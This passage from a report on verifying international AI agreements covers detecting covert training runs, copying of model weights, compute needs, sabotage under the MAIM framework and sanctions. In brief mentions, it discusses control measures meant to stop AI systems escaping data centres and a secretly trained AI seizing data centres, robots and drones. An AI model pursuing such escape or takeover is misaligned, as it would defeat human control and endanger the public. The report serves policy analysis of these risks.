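Governments could start improving their chances of detecting a secret training run before any agreement exists. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, made 23 recommendations on the automation of AI research. One is that intelligence agencies develop and use "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", meaning methods that do not depend on another country's permission. Another is that they improve how they collect and analyse information on foreign AI development.

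The proposal fits the think tank's preference for measures that cost little or have other benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Agencies could use the same information to enforce export controls, and negotiators could use it to independently check a rival's first declaration, which is where Friedman thinks the trustless system fails. The other verification recommendations, including a fully verifiable data centre built with industry, would mostly help with sites whose owners cooperate.

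Collecting records early would matter because old records become more useful once someone suspects something. After Iran declared Fordow, the IAEA bought archived commercial images and found construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, although Iran said that it had started in 2007. An agency that kept images, shipping records and lists of AI engineers from before an agreement could check a new tip against them within days. It would still need the tip, which for a small site would probably have to come from a person.

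## What is lost when detection comes after training ends

If inspectors find a training run a day after its last step, the operator already has the model. The weights are a file that the operator can copy, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. Late detection is still useful, because the weights do nothing until someone runs them on chips, and some of the harms that governments fear would take years of further work.

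### Copies that nobody can recall

DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about an hour and a half to send over a gigabit connection. Once copies spread, they can't all be recalled. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA models with researchers, somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people could still download copies elsewhere.

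A state that trained a model in secret would probably not publish it, so there might be only a few copies, all in places its officials control. Inspectors still couldn't confirm that they had found every copy. When South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs, the IAEA could check how much enriched uranium remained against records of how much the country had produced. Inspectors couldn't do a similar check for a model, because copying a file uses up no material they could measure.

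Copying is easier to prevent inside a monitored data centre. Astral Codex Ten explains that under the AI Futures Project's plan, network connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are meant to stop AI systems from escaping, but they would also hinder an operator who had trained a forbidden model on declared chips. Inspectors who discovered the run a month late might find the only copies still in the building. But the connection limit would be hard to apply at a busy site. Ten thousand copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, produce about 2 megabytes of text a second, and a connection that fast could carry DeepSeek v3's weights in four days.

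### Chips to run the model

Running a finished model takes chips, and how many depends on the use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a research team made of 10,000 copies of an AI system that does excellent research at about 100 times human speed. The table compares the chips needed for a team of that size and for a public chatbot, both running Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. The figures assume that the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed, each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and each member of the public uses 10,000 tokens a day.

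| Use | H100s | Power | Compared with the training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies working nonstop | 4,100 | 5 MW | A quarter of the size |
| 100 million members of the public | 95,000 | 120 MW | Almost six times the size |

The public service would perform as many operations every 47 days as the whole training run did. A company that secretly trained a model to sell would therefore need a much larger data centre than it used for training. It would also need customers, any of whom could ask where the model came from. If the company were detected only after training ended, it could still lose most of what it hoped to gain.

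The research team's owner could run it on a fraction of the training chips, at a site that uses less than 10 MW, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. The need for chips therefore hinders a state that wants weapons research or better AI much less than it hinders a company that wants customers.

A hidden model might also get access to chips that other people built. The reader of the AI Futures Project's plan who wanted to destroy the chip factories worried that someone could use a secretly trained, smarter AI to take over a few percent of the legal data centres, along with existing robots and drones. Without an advanced chip industry, the reader thought, a cheater would have to build all of these from scratch, and others would probably notice. Using a hidden model can also attract attention without revealing who is behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attacks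 carried out with AI may be harder to trace.

### How long the advantage lasts

A hidden model loses its advantage as legal models improve. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^25 FLOP, and a covert project finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP. Legal developers will catch up in about two years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and in almost six if it grows 50% a year. If the agreement also freezes research, they will never catch up, so a successful violation would stay valuable longest under the strictest agreements.

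The operator has to keep training to stay ahead of legal developers, and each new run gives observers another chance to find the project. An operator who wants the model for one purpose, such as designing a weapon, has less need to keep it up to date.

### When a single run does the damage

Late detection is least useful when a single run produces a model that can cause a catastrophe soon afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one person releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards could be enough for humans to lose control. To prevent that, observers would have to detect the run before it ended, or even before an earlier checkpoint, and they would seldom do so. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, their chance was 22%.

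A late warning might still help defenders, depending on the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient, while power grids and water systems sometimes run unpatched programs for years or decades. A government that learned of a hidden hacking model a month late could rush out browser updates, but it probably couldn't fix the grid in time. Treatments for an engineered virus would take even longer.

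Hendrycks and colleagues are particularly worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. They suggest that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a project found one month after the recursion began would have made ten months of progress at the old rate, and one found after three months would have made two and a half years of progress. Detection in the first month would still be very useful, but its value would fall about ten times as fast as usual.

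Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes the disputed hypothesis that AI systems able to do all AI research would set off a runaway feedback loop. If the hypothesis is right, a covert project could make slow progress for years and then, after one successful run, leave observers only months to respond.

### When the advantage builds up over years

If a project needs several years and many runs before it becomes dangerous, observers can miss the first run and still find the project in time. The table gives the chance that they find it before it becomes dangerous, using the 12-month mean time to detection (M) from the earlier examples and the two estimates from past secret programmes, 3.75 and 6.2 years.

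| Time the project needs | M = 12 months | M = 3.75 years | M = 6.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 year | 63% | 23% | 15% |
| 2 years | 86% | 41% | 28% |
| 5 years | 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 10 years | over 99% | 93% | 80% |

Observers who would almost certainly miss a single run would still find most projects that lasted ten years. This estimate is too optimistic if some kinds of project are almost impossible to find, but it shows why the speed of a covert project matters so much. Even at their historical pace, intelligence agencies have a good chance of finding a project that takes a decade, but usually not one that takes a year.

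### How fast a covert project could advance

The AI Futures Project thinks the covert project in its scenario would move slowly because it has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the group regards computing power as a key driver of progress. Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that a hidden military project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

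By one reader's account, the scenario has the agreement fully in place in early 2030, only a year before unrestricted racing would have produced superintelligence, yet the covert project doesn't get there until about 2044. The reader asked why a year's work would take more than ten years when the plan makes almost all new algorithms public. The group replied that the difference in computing power is enormous, and that the plan limits the benefit of better algorithms by having legal developers improve their models mainly with more chips.

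The size of the gap makes the reply plausible. If progress depended on computing alone, a project with a two-hundredth of the computing power would need 200 years to do a year's work. An estimate of 10 to 14 years depends on the project benefiting greatly from other people's ideas, or on sharply diminishing returns from adding chips to research.

But the estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor s each year, a project with 1/r of the computing power can match what the larger stock could do at the start after

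years = ln r ÷ ln s

The table compares the covert project with the 100 million H100-equivalents that do AI research at the start. The last column uses the group's median estimate, without accounting for detection, of how many chips China could divert.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 500,000 H100-equivalents (r = 200) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (r = 67) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under a treaty) | 13 years | 10 years |
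| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold (the top of the range Barnett cites) | 1.3 years | 1 year |

This calculation is crude because it assumes that the covert project learns of every improvement and can use it. It suggests that a decade is realistic only if an agreement slows algorithmic progress as well as limiting chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the project would catch up in four or five years, and at historical detection rates observers would have roughly a 50–70% chance of finding it by then.

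The AI Futures Project agrees that algorithms will reach covert projects. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about problems the plan leaves unsolved, a team member wrote that this was why the plan expands computing power while heavily limiting algorithmic progress. Another commenter asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms everyone else had agreed to avoid.

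In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from small amounts of data. Because the plan requires companies to publish their research, people around the world quickly notice. The scenario calls the discovery "a huge gift" to any covert project, and the American and Chinese leaders eventually agree to ban such work. By then any covert project could have read about the preliminary results, and it would have no reason to obey the ban.

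Publication may also discourage research, because a company gains less from an idea it has to share. But a commenter who had interviewed one of the plan's creators reported him as saying that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter argued that keeping research secret would be safer. A third replied that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm, and each could then secretly run it.

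### Time to respond

Detecting a project before it becomes dangerous helps only if governments then act in time. Israel bombed Syria's Al-Kibar reactor in September 2007, several months after photographs had confirmed its purpose, even though the target was a single building and Israel needed nobody's permission. After Iran's Fordow plant was exposed in September 2009, the UN Security Council took about nine months to agree on tougher sanctions.

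A response that takes nine months to arrive would come long after a typical 90-day training run had ended. Its effect on a longer project depends on how much time is left when observers find it. With an M of 3.75 years, observers have a 74% chance of finding a five-year project before it finishes, and a 68% chance of finding it at least nine months before. For a one-year project, those chances are 23% and 6%. Governments could shorten the delay by agreeing on their response in advance, but they would still have to agree that the evidence justified it.

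### Sabotage before a project is complete

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a faster response than diplomacy. They argue that states can already disable each other's AI projects, and that a state aiming for dominance should expect its rivals to do so. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. States that saw no advantage in starting a dangerous project might hold back without a treaty.

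The threat of attack works only if rivals see the project early enough. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states must expect rivals to strike a project "before it nears completion". An attack during training can damage the model or halt the run. A later attack can still destroy the chips that run the model, which would slow a project that depends on thousands of copies, but the owner may have stored the weights elsewhere. By then the AI may also be able to help the owner defend itself or strike back.

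Late sabotage works better against an activity that has to continue. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz years after the plant had started enriching uranium, and it still delayed Iran because the enrichment was not finished. Sabotage could similarly delay a covert AI project that needs several more training runs, but not one that already has the model it wanted.

Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic about detection. They say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and one unknown flaw in common workplace or phone software would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect an underground data centre to take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. For a site like Abilene, where the first building was running after 16 months, that would mean four to almost seven years, giving rivals time to find and sabotage it. Their case is strongest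 for a project of that size. It is much weaker for a site below 10 MW or inside a converted factory, where satellites give little warning. A state's secret project would also presumably protect its communications better than most companies do.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this dependence its main objection. It argues that such a standoff would stay stable only if countries could see much of each other's AI projects and had real opportunities to sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that could change. The agenda adds that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival states watch and interfere. It rates the risk of war in this scenario as high.

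*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan, which also relies on a threat of mutual destruction, in this case of each other's chips. In the discussion below the post, the critic pointed out that radar can show that nuclear missiles are in the air, but there is no comparably clear signal that an AI project has become dangerous. The critic compared this to relying on a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, to decide whether a nuclear launch had taken place. Leaders might then fail to respond to a real danger, or use the threat for unrelated reasons, such as crippling a rival whose economy depended more on AI.

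The AI Futures Project had earlier defended the plan as a significant improvement on having no arrangement. That may be true, but it doesn't make the threat reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce the ambiguity, partly so that rivals don't attack data centres that only serve consumers. Inspections would make sabotage less dangerous at sites that states open to inspectors, but a hidden site would stay ambiguous.

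History gives mixed evidence on whether states would carry out such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did attack Al-Kibar, but Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so detecting a covert AI project in either country early might not be enough to provoke an attack.

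### Sanctions after a project is found

Sanctions can start after a project has succeeded, because they restrict what its owner needs next. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest banning future chip shipments to anyone caught with unauthorised chips. If chips last about five years, as one reader of the AI Futures Project's plan assumed, a ban would gradually shrink the owner's stock while its rivals bought better hardware. That could hurt a project that needs many more runs. A ban would hurt China less than most countries, since Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, so other governments would have to restrict trade more broadly.

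The nuclear record suggests that sanctions are slow and often fail. The UN Security Council first imposed them on North Korea in 2006, and the country has since built more bombs. Iran did accept limits in 2015, six years after Fordow was exposed. It gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

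An operator that expects to keep its model may tolerate that pressure. Sanctions could still persuade a government to surrender its hidden chips and admit inspectors, which would prevent further runs. The inspectors could count the chips, as they counted Iran's centrifuges, but they would have to rely on the government's word that it had deleted the weights.
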